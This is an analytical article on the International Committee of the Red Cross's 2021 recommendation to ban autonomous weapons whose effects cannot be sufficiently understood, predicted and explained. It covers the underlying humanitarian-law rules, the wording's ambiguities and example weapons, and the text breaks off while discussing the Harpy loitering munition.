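# The Red Cross's 2021 recommendation to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons

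## Autonomous weapons and the laws of war before 2021

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Landmines and some of the guns that protect warships from missiles work this way. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, asked governments to adopt a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Its main example was a weapon controlled by machine learning, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The request was based on legal rules much older than the technology, and it followed ten years in which the ICRC had written about predictability without endorsing a treaty.

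### The ICRC's part in weapons law

The ICRC dates from 1863. A year earlier, its founder, Henry Dunant, had warned that new technologies threatened to make war more barbaric (ICRC, 2005). The statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which governments adopt together with the Movement's own bodies, give the ICRC the task of working for international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how parties may fight wars and whom and what they may attack. The ICRC makes no law and has no vote in treaty talks, but two of its own lawyers, Dörmann and Maresca, call it the "promoter and guardian" of IHL in *The International Committee of the Red Cross and Its Contribution* and trace its close involvement in treaty negotiations to this status.

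The ICRC's record on particular weapons adds weight to its views. In 1918 it appealed against poison gas, and states outlawed the use of gas in war in 1925. It later argued for bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, which states adopted in 1995 and 1997 respectively. The campaign against mines drew on evidence from people who had treated the victims, but on autonomous weapons the ICRC has had to argue mostly from how the weapons function.

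The ICRC also wrote the standard reference on customary IHL, the unwritten law that develops from what states consistently do and accept as binding. Customary IHL binds even states that have not joined the relevant treaty. MacLaren and Schwendimann recount in *An Exercise in the Development of International Law* that the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent assigned the study to the ICRC, whose president presented it a decade later, in March 2005. The study is evidence of the law, not a source of it, but the ICRC cited one of the study's numbered rules when it wrote in 2021 that certain autonomous weapons were already unlawful.

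### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC (2021) defined autonomous weapons as weapons that "fire themselves". A person or an object triggers them, and the user does not choose, or know exactly, when or where that will happen. An earlier working definition referred to autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC kept this definition broad on purpose. At a meeting it held in March 2016 with 20 states and 14 independent experts, it explained that the definition was based on the human's remaining role, and so covered both "highly automated" and "fully autonomous" weapons (ICRC, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2016). Some participants objected that a definition covering weapons that states already considered lawful was too broad to use for regulation. The European Society of International Law essay *Filling the Empty Box* points out that the US Department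 of Defense also defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and engage targets without human intervention.

A match between the weapon's sensor readings and a "target profile" triggers the weapon. The profile is a general description in terms that a sensor can measure, such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle, or its speed and direction. A mine's profile is among the crudest because it is only a minimum weight on a plate, which a farmer can match as well as a soldier.

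Because the target profile is general, the user does not choose the specific target, as users of other weapons do. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) illustrates this with an armoured vehicle. A commander with an ordinary weapon attacks a particular vehicle at a specific place and time, while a commander who activates an autonomous weapon agrees in advance to a strike on any vehicle that fits the signature, somewhere within an area of square kilometres and at some point in the next minutes or hours. Distance and delay do not by themselves make a weapon autonomous. A cruise missile may fly for a long time, but a person has chosen its target.

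Armed forces already use several kinds:

- Close-in guns on warships shoot down incoming missiles, and the Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM) does similar work for military bases. A speaker at the 2016 meeting described how the C-RAM computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and works out from them the zones in which it will fire. The commander decides when to switch the system on and can stop it at any time.
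- Active protection systems defend tanks. The Israeli-made Trophy uses radar to detect an incoming rocket or missile, calculates whether it will hit the vehicle, and if so fires a burst of small metal balls at it.
- Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, have autonomous modes for use against military radars.
- Mines are the oldest example and the least sophisticated.

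Militaries have tightly restricted their use of autonomous weapons other than mines. The ICRC observed in 2021 that most of these weapons attacked only military objects, ran in autonomous mode for short periods and operated where there were no civilians, and that a human operator supervised almost all of them in real time. It knew of no autonomous weapon in use against people except anti-personnel mines. However, remote-controlled "sentry guns" at some borders could already identify human targets autonomously and needed only an operator's permission to fire. A software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, could remove that requirement.

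Autonomous weapons do not need machine learning. Existing systems such as air defences generally run on simple rule-based software, according to the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019). An engineer can read in the code that if the radar shows x, the gun does y. Developers instead train a machine-learning system on large numbers of examples, such as images of vehicles, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal settings until its answers are right often enough. These settings may be millions of numbers that mean nothing to a person reading them. This creates the "black box" problem, in which people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. They therefore have trouble predicting what the system will do with an input unlike those it was trained on. Tests can cover only a sample of the situations that a battlefield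 might produce. If the software keeps learning after deployment, even good test results go out of date because the system has changed since it was tested.

### Three legal rules

Apart from the treaties on mines, international humanitarian law has no rules specific to autonomous weapons. Its general rules apply to them as to any other weapon, and most of the argument about unpredictability is based on three of these rules.

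Rule 71 of the ICRC's customary law study forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon falls under the ban if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as international humanitarian law requires. The test applies to the weapon's normal or expected uses, so the possibility of unusual misuse does not make it unlawful. Biological weapons are the standard example. An army might release a pathogen over an enemy barracks, but it could not then control the disease's spread among soldiers and civilians. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice treated the ban on weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets as an "intransgressible" principle of customary law.

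Another rule governs how weapons are used. It prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which strike military targets and civilians without distinction. Even an attack with a lawful weapon can be indiscriminate, as when a soldier fires a rifle blindly down a crowded street. The definition appears in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and in Rule 12 of the customary law study. It covers attacks not aimed at a specific military objective and attacks using means that cannot be aimed or contained. States adopted the article by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it, fearing that such a complex provision would hamper its defence against an invader, but later ratified the protocol without a reservation on the point.

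The ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and the ban on indiscriminate attacks share much of their wording but lead to very different results. No commander, however careful, may use a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, but if only certain uses of a weapon are indiscriminate, limits on place, time and target may be enough. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) makes the same distinction: a lawful weapon must be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances, while the ban on indiscriminate attacks applies to the circumstances of the particular attack.

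The ban on weapons whose effects cannot be limited "as required" by IHL has a weakness, because it assumes that one knows what IHL requires. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, its commentary on Rule 12, concedes that this "begs the question as to what those limitations are". It adds that state practice points to weapons with effects that are uncontrollable in time and space. That description fits a plague well, but it is much less obvious that it fits a drone with an opaque image recogniser, which hits one thing at a time but perhaps the wrong thing. The commentary does not settle whether such a drone is covered.

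The remaining rule, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, is procedural. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a legal review. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the protocol does not provide for an outside examiner. The ICRC describes reviews as a common-sense measure for states that have not joined the protocol, including the United States. The reviewer has to predict how the weapon will behave in normal use before anyone has used it in war.

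### The CCW and its expert group

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its prohibitions and restrictions are in attached protocols, which cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, and the parties can add new ones. They decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision by objecting. This rule keeps the major military powers involved in the talks. After failing to get a complete ban on anti-personnel mines through the CCW in the 1990s, a large group of states negotiated the 1997 mine ban treaty outside it.

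Informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. The name is slightly misleading, because the participants are national delegations that speak for their governments. The ICRC attends and submits papers.

The GGE's main result before 2021 was a list of eleven Guiding Principles, which the CCW parties adopted in 2019. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Human-machine interaction should ensure that any use complies with the law, and a responsible chain of command must be in place. Other principles restate the duty of legal review, call for states to assess risks and guard against hacking, theft and proliferation, and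 warn against describing the technology in human terms. The last names the CCW as an appropriate forum for the subject.

The principles are not binding. They do not mention predictability, define an autonomous weapon or rule any out. In 2019 the GGE recorded that the type and degree of human involvement needed further clarification. The parties asked it to work towards recommendations on "aspects of the normative and operational framework", wording that governments for and against a treaty could both accept.

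### What the ICRC wrote about predictability, 2011 to 2020

The ICRC first publicly raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011, in a report on the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts. In that report it called on states to consider carefully the legal, ethical and societal issues, according to *Autonomous weapon systems*, the ICRC's record of an expert meeting it held in March 2014. From 2015 the ICRC urged states to agree on international limits.

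At the 2016 meeting, one speaker called predictability the key question for compliance with IHL, and suggested that a weapon whose compliance nobody could reasonably predict might be "unlawfully autonomous". When participants asked about machines that learn, one speaker replied that a designer could let a weapon adapt in some functions and strictly limit it in others, but that even a robot with a tightly restricted target list might do damage if it was free to find its own route and drove through a village. Another thought that adaptation would prevent commanders from meeting their legal duties, because they would not know when, how or where the weapon would attack.

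The April 2018 ethics report defined predictability as knowledge of how a weapon will likely function in any given circumstances of use and what effects will likely result. It defined reliability as how consistently the weapon works as intended. The report acknowledged that no weapon is completely predictable, even under direct human control. But it said a system that keeps learning after its tests would be "inherently unpredictable", and that if such a system controlled targeting, it would break the link between what the user intended and what happened. In a footnote, the ICRC added that it found it difficult to see how a weapon that changes its own functioning could ever pass a legal review, since the test results would be valid only at the time of testing.

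The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (August 2019), a paper for the GGE, distinguished knowing the process by which a system carries out its task (predictability in the narrow sense) from knowing the outcome (predictability in the broad sense). A landmine is predictable only in the narrow sense, because its mechanism is easy to understand but nobody knows who will step on it. All autonomous weapons are unpredictable in the broad sense to some degree, because the environment triggers them, and the ICRC thought that limits on task, area and duration could reduce this problem. Machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense, and restricting a weapon's patrol area does not make its neural network easier to interpret. The paper concluded with doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

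In 2018 the sharpest legal objection was to weapons that keep changing after they are tested. By 2019 the objection also covered opacity, which affects a trained system even if its settings never change again. A ban on weapons that keep changing would cover far fewer weapons than a ban that also included opaque ones.

The fullest treatment before 2021 came from a joint project between the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) did not write *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* officially for either institution, but the ICRC later cited it as part of the basis for its position. They argued that people can limit a weapon's effects only if they can reasonably foresee how it will function and with what result. This can be difficult even with simple rule-based weapons, they wrote, because a house may stop being a military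 objective, or civilians may move in next door, between activation and strike. They reserved the label "unpredictable by design" for weapons that use machine learning to adapt their targeting after activation, which is closer to the narrow concern of 2018 than to the wider one of 2019.

Boulanin and colleagues proposed three forms of human control: limits on the weapon's targets, area and time of operation; control of the environment, for instance by keeping civilians out; and supervision by an operator who can intervene. They wrote that the user needs "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects. Experts at the project's workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 had disagreed about how long such measures would be necessary. Some saw them as a response to technical shortcomings that better engineering might remove. Others held that international humanitarian law requires the people who plan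 and carry out attacks to make judgements in context, whatever the machine can do. Boulanin and colleagues found that both groups could accept the same practical measures for now, and based their recommendations on that agreement.

The report did not specify what legal form the measures should take, referring throughout to "rules, standards or best practices". The ICRC took the same position in July 2020, when it commented on the GGE's Guiding Principles and proposed limits on predictability, targets, duration and situations of use. By its own account, it left open until May 2021 whether such limits should be binding law, policy standards or practices shared by states.

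## What the ICRC recommended in May 2021, and its reasoning

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC took a new position, calling on states to adopt a treaty with binding rules on autonomous weapons. Its president, Peter Maurer, presented the position to diplomats in an online briefing. The position is about two pages long, and a background paper of about a dozen pages gives the reasons.

Neither document is a draft treaty. In his speech *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Maurer said that all the recommendations would need further elaboration and that states would decide on the content of any new rules. In the background paper, the ICRC likewise invited states to discuss "what exactly would fall under the purview" of the bans. The exact wording is still worth reading closely because later drafts started from it.

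### The three recommendations

The ICRC asked for two bans and a set of restrictions:

1. States should expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons. The best way to do so would be to ban those "designed or used" so that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".
2. States should rule out the use of autonomous weapons to target human beings, by banning those "designed or used to apply force against persons".
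3. States should regulate all other autonomous weapons. They could limit the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature. They could also limit how long, how widely and on what scale the weapons operate, and confine them to situations without civilians. A human should be able to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene and switch it off in time.

The ICRC gave different reasons for the two bans. It opposed targeting people primarily on ethical grounds and secondarily on legal ones. It called such targeting "death by algorithm", and added that a general target profile cannot capture the many ways in which a soldier might surrender or a civilian might stop taking part in the fighting. This ban would cover even a perfectly predictable weapon. Against unpredictable weapons, the ICRC mainly argued that international humanitarian law (IHL) already forbids them.

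This explains the word "expressly", which appears only in the recommendation on unpredictable weapons. A treaty would state explicitly what the general law already implied. The French version, *Position du CICR sur les systèmes d’armes autonomes*, keeps the contrast by saying that unpredictable weapons should be "formellement exclus", while the use of autonomous weapons against people should simply be "exclue". The Spanish version, *Posición del CICR sobre los sistemas de armas autónomos*, loses the contrast because it uses the same verb, "prohibirse", for both.

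### The wording of the ban on unpredictable weapons

The words "designed or used" mean that the ban can apply because of a weapon's design or because of how it is used. A weapon may be unpredictable by design because its control software is opaque wherever it is deployed. A well-understood weapon may also become unpredictable in use, because a commander sends it somewhere its behaviour is hard to foresee. The ICRC had technical grounds for covering both. In its 2019 paper on autonomy and robotics, it explained that predictability depends on the environment and the complexity of the task as well as on the design, so a system that functions predictably in one place may not do so in another.

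The legal grounds for including "used" are weaker. On unpredictability, the ICRC relied on only one rule about weapons, Rule 71 on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, under which weapons are assessed by their normal or expected uses. A commander who uses a sound weapon in an unsuitable place violates the separate ban on indiscriminate attacks. The phrase "normal or expected circumstances of use" appears in the ICRC's legal analysis but not in the recommendation. Presumably the ICRC meant to ban the reckless use and leave the weapon available for other uses, but the recommendation's wording prohibits the weapon itself. Weapons treaties also usually list the forbidden acts, such as developing, stockpiling or transferring the weapon, and the recommendation does not.

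The ICRC used "effects" broadly, to include who or what a weapon hits as well as the spreading harm that the word suggests with biological weapons. It wrote that the user of an unpredictable weapon cannot know whether it will target civilians or combatants, civilian or military objects, or whether its effects will stay within legal limits. Not knowing the target seems to fit more naturally under the other half of Rule 71, which concerns weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, but the 2021 argument relies mainly on the user's inability to "control and limit" effects.

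It is also odd to speak of understanding or explaining a weapon's effects. One can predict an effect, but one usually understands and explains the mechanism behind it. Elsewhere in the background paper, the ICRC applied "understand", "predict" and "explain" to the process by which the weapon functions. The two wordings give different results for a landmine, because its mechanism is predictable but its victims are not. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* redrafted the wording in 2024 and made functioning and effects separate tests.

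The English clause does not specify who must understand the weapon. The engineers who built it may know far more about it than the lieutenant who launches it. The Chinese version, the ICRC's *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的立场* (2021), refers to people in general. The background paper specifies the people entrusted with the weapon's legal review and those responsible for complying with the law while it is in use. A state could not meet this standard by showing only that the manufacturer understood the weapon.

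The ICRC wrote that machine learning makes it extremely difficult for humans "to understand and, therefore, to predict and explain" how a weapon functions. On this view, predicting what a weapon will do before a strike and explaining what it did afterward both depend on understanding how it works.

### Two sources of unpredictability

All autonomous weapons share one source of unpredictability, because the user does not choose the target, time or place of a strike. Maurer asked his audience to imagine a weapon whose sensor responds to civilian buses because they are shaped like soldiers' transport vehicles. The weapon starts striking all buses over a wide area, and the user cannot deactivate it. Such a weapon would not need artificial intelligence, since a simple shape-matching program that an engineer could read line by line would be enough.

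Some governments had argued that there was too little evidence of harm to justify new rules. In *Autonomous weapons*, a statement for the expert group's March 2022 session, the ICRC replied that autonomous weapons belong to the older category of "victim-activated weapons", whose dangers to civilians are well documented. It was referring to evidence about mines. That evidence supports the general point that weapons triggered by their surroundings can harm the wrong people, but it is little help in estimating how often a modern sensor would confuse a bus with a troop carrier.

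According to the ICRC, this unpredictability grows when armed forces use autonomous weapons against more kinds of target, for longer, over wider areas, in more crowded and changeable places and with less human involvement. It shrinks on the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, or inside a fenced military compound. The ICRC expected armed forces to move toward the riskier uses because of the advantages that supporters hoped for. Autonomous weapons can react faster than people, keep an enemy out of an area without soldiers present, continue attacking when the enemy jams communications, and operate in numbers too large for individual remote control.

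Machine learning introduces "an additional dimension of unpredictability at the design level". The ICRC stressed that this black-box problem, the opacity of the software, arises "irrespective of its environment of use". SafeGround's *Stay In Command ICRC Perspective* (2025) includes a spoken explanation that unpredictability exists in all autonomous weapons and that software that is "not properly understood, or that even changes its functioning over time" can compound it.

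Limits on area, duration and targets do not make opaque software easier to understand. This helps to explain why the ICRC thought restrictions were enough for a warship's anti-missile gun but wanted a ban on opaque weapons. However, it did not assign each recommendation to one source of unpredictability, and the two do not match exactly, because the word "used" means the ban could also cover a transparent weapon used in the wrong place.

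The phrase "irrespective of its environment of use" is also true only of the process, because the effects of an opaque weapon depend on where it is used. An image recogniser that sometimes mistakes fishing boats for patrol boats is dangerous near a harbour and almost harmless where there are no fishing boats, although its workings are equally obscure in both places. Since the recommended ban concerns effects, showing that a weapon is opaque is not enough to place it under the ban. One must also show that the opacity leaves people unable to foresee or contain what the weapon does.

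### The legal argument, step by step

The ICRC set out its legal argument in three dense paragraphs. The main line has five steps:

1. The surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon, so the user does not choose or know the specific target, time or place of a strike.
2. If the people responsible for using the weapon cannot reasonably anticipate what will trigger it, they cannot know whether it will hit civilians or combatants, civilian or military objects.
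3. They therefore cannot control the weapon's effects or limit them as IHL requires.
4. If this is the case in the weapon's normal or expected circumstances of use, the weapon is indiscriminate by nature.
5. Customary law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so it already prohibits some autonomous weapons.

Two more arguments do not depend on this conclusion:

6. If a weapon's functioning is opaque, the people who carry out its legal review cannot reasonably determine whether it is lawful. Nor can the people who must apply the law while using it.
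7. If nobody can explain why the weapon struck a particular person or object, nobody can hold those responsible for violations to account.

The five steps of the main argument support only the "predict" requirement. They concern what the user can anticipate, so the argument would not apply to a user who could reliably anticipate what would trigger the weapon, even one who had no idea how the software worked. Understanding matters here only as a way to make good predictions.

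The argument about legal review supports the word "understand". The background paper does not discuss whether a reviewer could rely on test results instead of understanding the system, but the ICRC had addressed this in 2019. Tests cover only a sample of situations, and nobody can know what percentage of a complex system's possible outputs they cover. Computer simulations add more cases, but someone then has to show that the simulation resembles the real world. Understanding the system fills part of the gap. A reviewer of an opaque system can rely only on tests, but one who knows that a gun fires at anything above a certain speed on a certain path can predict how it will treat an object that no test included.

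The word "explained" in the recommendation comes from the argument about accountability. If an autonomous weapon destroys an ambulance, the commander may have activated it in the wrong place, the developers may have trained it on poor data, or the enemy may have deliberately deceived its sensors. Different people would be responsible in each case, and in the last, the weapon's user may have committed no crime. Investigators who cannot tell which explanation is correct will struggle to prove a case against anyone.

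The ICRC claimed more than these arguments establish. It classed weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain as "inherently indiscriminate" and so already prohibited. But Rule 71 does not require anyone to be able to explain a strike afterwards. If users could foresee and contain a weapon's effects, it would be strange to call it indiscriminate just because its individual strikes were hard to explain. There may be good reasons to ban such a weapon, but they concern justice for victims and trustworthy reviews. The proposed ban therefore seems to add to existing law by covering weapons whose effects cannot be sufficiently explained, and perhaps also those whose effects cannot be sufficiently understood.

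The move from the second step to the third also has a gap. A person who cannot predict what will trigger a weapon may still be able to limit its effects by using it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects to hit. The ICRC recommended this kind of limit for the weapons it did not want to ban. The argument is therefore strongest against weapons that armed forces would normally use near civilians. It is much weaker against a weapon built only for use in empty waters, because the fourth step concerns normal and expected circumstances, in which that weapon's effects would be limited.

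The ICRC later closed this gap with a stronger premise. In its paper on autonomous weapons and IHL, first published in 2025, it wrote that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain would be "tantamount to blind firing". Someone who fires blindly does not aim at a military objective, whether or not civilians are near. On that view, even using the weapon in empty waters is objectionable, because the user has not directed it at anything in particular. But users of all autonomous weapons leave the specific target open to some extent, so the comparison again needs a threshold.

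### The comparison with human soldiers

The ICRC rejected the argument, often made by supporters of autonomous weapons, that machines will comply with the law better than people because a sensor would not make the mistakes of a tired or frightened soldier. It answered that humans use both autonomous and other weapons and remain legally responsible in both cases. The proper comparison is therefore between people using weapons against targets they choose and people using weapons against targets they do not specifically choose. The ICRC also argued that autonomous weapons worsen any difficulty commanders already have in anticipating the effects of an attack.

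The ICRC gave a similar answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are more precise. It counted knowing what one is attacking as part of precision, and a commander who activates an autonomous weapon knows less about the eventual target than one who chooses the target. It added that armed forces could still use new technology to improve precision even if states limited autonomous weapons. Maurer said the same of technology that improves human decision-making.

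The reframing is right about who bears the legal duties, but it does not settle which practice would kill fewer civilians. The ICRC inferred from how the weapons function that autonomy makes things worse, and offered no figures on errors. A weapon could hit fewer wrong targets even if the commander knew less about each target in advance. Comparing error rates would matter to someone who cares mainly about the number of civilian deaths. It matters less to the ICRC's legal argument, because the user has a duty to limit the effects of each attack, however well the weapon performs on average.

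### Why ask for a ban on something already unlawful

The ICRC wanted new rules to clarify how existing law constrains autonomous weapon systems (AWS) and to supplement that law where needed, including on ethical questions. For the ban on unpredictable weapons, it emphasised clarification, which could make a treaty useful even if existing law already prohibits them. A treaty would "help clarify which AWS would be deemed indiscriminate". The ICRC also worried that, without specific rules, armed forces would develop habits that weakened existing protections for civilians. This is a particular danger for customary law, which develops from what states do and accept.

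Maurer said that the general rules of war apply to new weapons, but that states had also regularly adopted specific rules, sometimes as a preventive step. He cited as precedents the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration on exploding bullets and the ban on blinding lasers more than a century later.

The ICRC expected the ban on unpredictable weapons to be relatively easy to accept. It pointed out that states had already recognised that weapons must be sufficiently predictable, both for legal compliance and for practical military reasons. A commander has little use for a weapon that might attack friendly forces. States also generally agreed that inherently indiscriminate weapons were illegal. But this support is for general principles, which a government can accept while denying that any weapon it plans to build is unpredictable or indiscriminate.

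The ICRC said that a political declaration, technical standards for testing, and national moratoria on developing or buying autonomous weapons could complement binding rules. It took a firmer position in March 2022, when it told the expert group that, judging by eight years of talks, measures without legal force would not be an effective or timely response on their own.

### Machine learning in the text

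The ICRC did not ask for a ban on machine learning in weapons. Its two-page position does not mention machine learning or artificial intelligence, and the background paper mentions them only as examples. There, the ICRC wrote that a weapon's functioning could be opaque "notably due to reliance on" them, or because it changes during use in a way that affects the weapon's strikes, for example when machine learning alters the targeting parameters over time.

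Machine learning thus illustrates both of the ICRC's earlier objections, opacity and change after deployment. In 2019, the ICRC explained that developers of most civilian applications stop training a system before they release it, because combining training with use leads to more errors and failures. Its example of a system that kept learning was a chatbot that soon expressed extremist views.

Maurer spoke of "machine learning software that writes its own rules". This blurs the distinction between software that learns its rules in the laboratory, before deployment, and software that keeps learning in use. Most trained systems are of the first kind, but the phrase may suggest a weapon that changes its rules during a battle.

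Machine learning is only an example, so a weapon that uses it may be lawful under the proposed ban. The user might still understand its limits well enough and foresee its effects, particularly if the task is narrow and the setting simple. The ICRC was concerned with changes that affect the use of force, so machine learning that only helps a weapon navigate is not the problem either. A weapon without any machine learning may also fall under the ban. The ICRC had noted that added complexity makes even rule-based software less predictable, and that a swarm of robots can behave in ways nobody planned because so many systems interact.

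An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't tie the rule to one technology. A ban on "neural networks" would miss whatever engineers invent next, and it would also prohibit harmless uses. The drawback is that a manufacturer cannot tell from the kind of software whether a weapon is legal. Its legality depends on how well people can understand, predict and explain its effects, so the question is again what "sufficiently" means.

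### How predictable is sufficiently predictable?

The ICRC wrote that "a degree of unpredictability is inherent" in the effects of all autonomous weapons, so a ban on every degree of unpredictability would cover all of them. The ICRC cannot have meant that, since its third recommendation regulates the autonomous weapons that remain lawful. The word "sufficiently" in the proposed ban therefore has to separate prohibited weapons from regulated ones, but neither the position nor the background paper defines it.

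In its background paper, the ICRC asked what users could "reasonably anticipate" and what reviewers could "reasonably determine". It said that existing limits on time and area help users to be "reasonably certain" at launch that an attack will comply with IHL. Boulanin and colleagues had similarly asked for "reasonable certainty" the year before. These phrases suggest a familiar kind of legal standard, the judgement of a competent and careful person. This standard requires more than a commander's hope that things will go well, but less than perfect foresight.

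The ICRC referred to states' recognition of the need for "sufficient predictability" for compliance with IHL. This suggests that a weapon is predictable enough if its users can apply the law's requirements to it. That makes the ban consistent with existing law but also somewhat circular. A state that consults the treaty to find out whether its weapon is unlawfully indiscriminate would have to determine whether the weapon is predictable enough to use lawfully. The promised clarification would have to come from somewhere else, such as a list of examples or a more detailed test.

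The ICRC had already shown in 2019 why a numerical threshold, though clearer, is hard to set. Its example was a self-driving car whose software identifies an object as "89% stop sign" or "94% pedestrian". It is unclear what these figures indicate about the car's predictability, or whether they ought to be 99.9%. Even if regulators chose a figure, nobody could be certain that a system had reached it, because every measurement is an estimate from a limited set of tests. Strict standards existed for simpler systems such as aircraft autopilots, but the methods did not yet extend to more complex ones.

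The measurement is even harder in war, because the user has to assume that the enemy will constantly try to deceive the weapon. Researchers had shown that a few small stickers on a stop sign could make an image recognition system classify it as a speed limit sign. A success rate from peacetime trials may therefore be a poor guide to performance against an opponent who has studied the system.

The threshold probably also has to vary with the setting, since an error rate that might be tolerable against missiles over open sea might be intolerable in a town. If so, what counts as "sufficiently" depends on the weapon, the task and the place together, and whether the ban applies will often depend on the word "used". This fits the technical evidence on predictability better than it fits the idea of a weapon that is unlawful by nature, which no commander may use anywhere.

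The translations show that the word "sufficiently" has no fixed strength. The French text uses "suffisamment". The ICRC's Spanish text uses "adecuadamente" ("adequately") and puts it at the end of the phrase, where it more clearly applies to all three verbs. In English, one could read "sufficiently" as applying only to "understood", but this would leave "predicted" and "explained" without any threshold and produce the absurdly wide ban described above. The Spanish also replaces "understood" with "conocerse" ("known"), which is a weaker requirement because a user may know what effects a weapon has without understanding why it has them.

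### One failure or three?

The phrase "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" is ambiguous. The ban could cover a weapon that fails even one of these three requirements, or only a weapon that fails all three. Similarly, a job advertisement that excludes anyone who "cannot read, write and drive" might exclude people who can read and write but can't drive, or only people who lack all three skills.

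The readings differ on an important kind of weapon. For example, a weapon might use an image recogniser that has performed consistently over a very large number of realistic trials. Its users can predict its effects fairly well from that record, but nobody can explain why it classified a particular vehicle as a tank. The ban covers this weapon if one failure is enough, but if all three are necessary, the ban allows it and almost any other opaque weapon with a good enough test record.

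Most of the evidence favours the stricter reading, on which failing any one test is enough to prohibit a weapon. The ICRC gave separate reasons for requiring each ability. Users must be able to anticipate a strike to limit the weapon's effects, and people must be able to explain it to hold violators to account. The ICRC also treated opacity alone as enough to prevent anyone from determining whether a weapon is lawful. These arguments would be pointless if a weapon had to pass only one test.

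The French and Spanish versions weakly support the same reading. Both join the verbs with "and" ("et", "y") after a negative. A drafter who meant that none of the three was possible would more naturally have used "ni" ("nor" in both languages). The executive summary that the ICRC added to its later paper on IHL says "understood, predicted or explained", which makes one failure enough, although the recommendation in the body of that paper still has "and".

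In the ICRC's own account, though, the verbs are connected. If understanding makes prediction and explanation possible, the three will usually be present or absent together, and a drafter might well have used "and" to describe a single condition. The ICRC also kept the "and" when it repeated the clause after the expert group's July 2022 session, in another statement headed *Autonomous weapons*, so it may not have seen a difference worth marking.

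The choice of reading also affects how strict a standard "sufficiently" should set. If one failure is enough to prohibit a weapon, the standard for each verb has to be fairly lenient, because the user of even the simplest autonomous weapon cannot predict exactly what it will strike. Otherwise the ban will cover weapons that the ICRC wanted only to regulate. If all three failures are necessary, states could set a high standard for each verb and still prohibit very little. A government could therefore accept the exact wording of the 2021 sentence while intending to ban either most opaque weapons or hardly any.

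## Which weapons the rule would ban: four examples

The ICRC's 2021 documents describe unpredictable autonomous weapons but do not name one. Four examples help show what the ban would take out of service: a munition that hunts radars with a fixed list of signals, a drone whose image classifier stopped learning before launch, a weapon whose targeting settings change in flight, and a swarm. The test for each is whether the people who review and use it can sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. A weapon may meet one of these requirements and fail another, so some of the answers are conditional.

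### Average performance and single strikes

About eight months before the ICRC took its position, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a study of the same problem, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020). The study asked how predictable and understandable an AI weapon should be for a given use, and how anyone could assure this. *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's announcement of the study, said there was too little clarity about how such thresholds relate to existing law, or how to measure and enforce them. The ICRC's recommendation used the word "sufficiently" without resolving these questions.

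*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) takes from Holland Michel's study a distinction between technical and operational predictability. Technical predictability is a system's ability to do its task as accurately and reliably as it did in testing. Operational predictability is the degree to which people can anticipate the system's individual actions, which depends on the surroundings, the enemy and how well the operator understands the system. A technically predictable weapon can be operationally unpredictable, performing as well in the field as it did in trials while nobody can predict its next strike. The ICRC's own 2019 distinction is between knowing a system's process and knowing its outcome, whereas both of Holland Michel's categories concern outcomes, technical predictability on average and operational predictability case by case.

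### An anti-radar munition with a fixed list of signals

The Harpy, from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is an unmanned aircraft that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. IAI's brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), describes it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". According to SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), loitering weapons of this type fly to an area their users set before launch, then switch on a seeker that searches for radars. They may follow pre-programmed rules about which radars to attack first, and if they find none of those, they move on to secondary targets.

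Neither IAI nor SIPRI explains how the seeker distinguishes one radar from another. Suppose it compares each signal with a list of radar signatures that a person loaded before launch and that doesn't change in flight. An officer could then read the list and understand what triggers a strike. The officer could also predict what kind of object the weapon will hit, in what area and by what time, but not which radar, because that depends on which radars are transmitting. The explanation for a strike would simply be that the object was sending a signal that matched an entry closely enough.

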